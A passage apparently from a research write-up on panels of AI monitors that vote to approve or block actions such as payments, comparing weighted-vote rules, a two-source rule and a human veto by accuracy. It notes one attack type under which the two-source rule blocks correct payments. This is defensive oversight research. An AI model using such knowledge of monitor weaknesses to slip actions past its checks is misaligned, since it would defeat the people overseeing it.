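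The result is limited because the payments were artificial and because the two-source rule would block correct payments in one type of attack, where the only monitors that still reliably approved them all used the same source. Adding a simple program that compares the payment details with the company's records solved this problem in the tests. When Zanolini used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra as monitors, the two-source rule and several weighted votes were equally accurate, with no mistakes on the test cases.

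### Accuracy and other reasons for a rule

The most accurate rule may give a human reviewer very little say. Suppose an equally accurate human replaces monitor E, which has an accuracy of 0.7. Under [5; 3, 2, 2, 1, 1], the other members can approve many actions against the human's advice.

The organisation might therefore give the human a veto and otherwise keep the rule. The panel then approves 2.7% of harmful actions and blocks 33.3% of safe ones. Its accuracy falls from 94.0% to 82.0%, and no other rule that gives the human a veto is more accurate. Raising the quota to 7 instead would be a better way to reduce harm, since the panel would approve fewer harmful actions and block fewer safe ones.

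The veto therefore needs a justification from outside these calculations. The law may require a human decision, as the EU AI Act does for some biometric identifications, or the organisation may want someone who can be held accountable for the outcome. The human may also notice harmful actions that every monitor misses, which the calculations leave out because they assume independent errors. Gradient Institute recommends combining AI judges with human review and rule-based checks for this reason.

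People may use a panel for reasons other than accuracy. Shu mentions protection against one judge failing or changing over time, and rules that require verdicts from several providers, but does not test these benefits.

An organisation can set such requirements first and then look for the most accurate rule that meets them. If at least one human must approve, the panel refuses every action that no human has approved and uses the log-odds vote for the rest. When errors are independent, this is the most accurate rule that meets the requirement. Under this rule, an action must pass two weighted votes, one that weighs the evidence and one that counts human approvals. Sometimes a single weighted vote can replace both, which the linear program can check.
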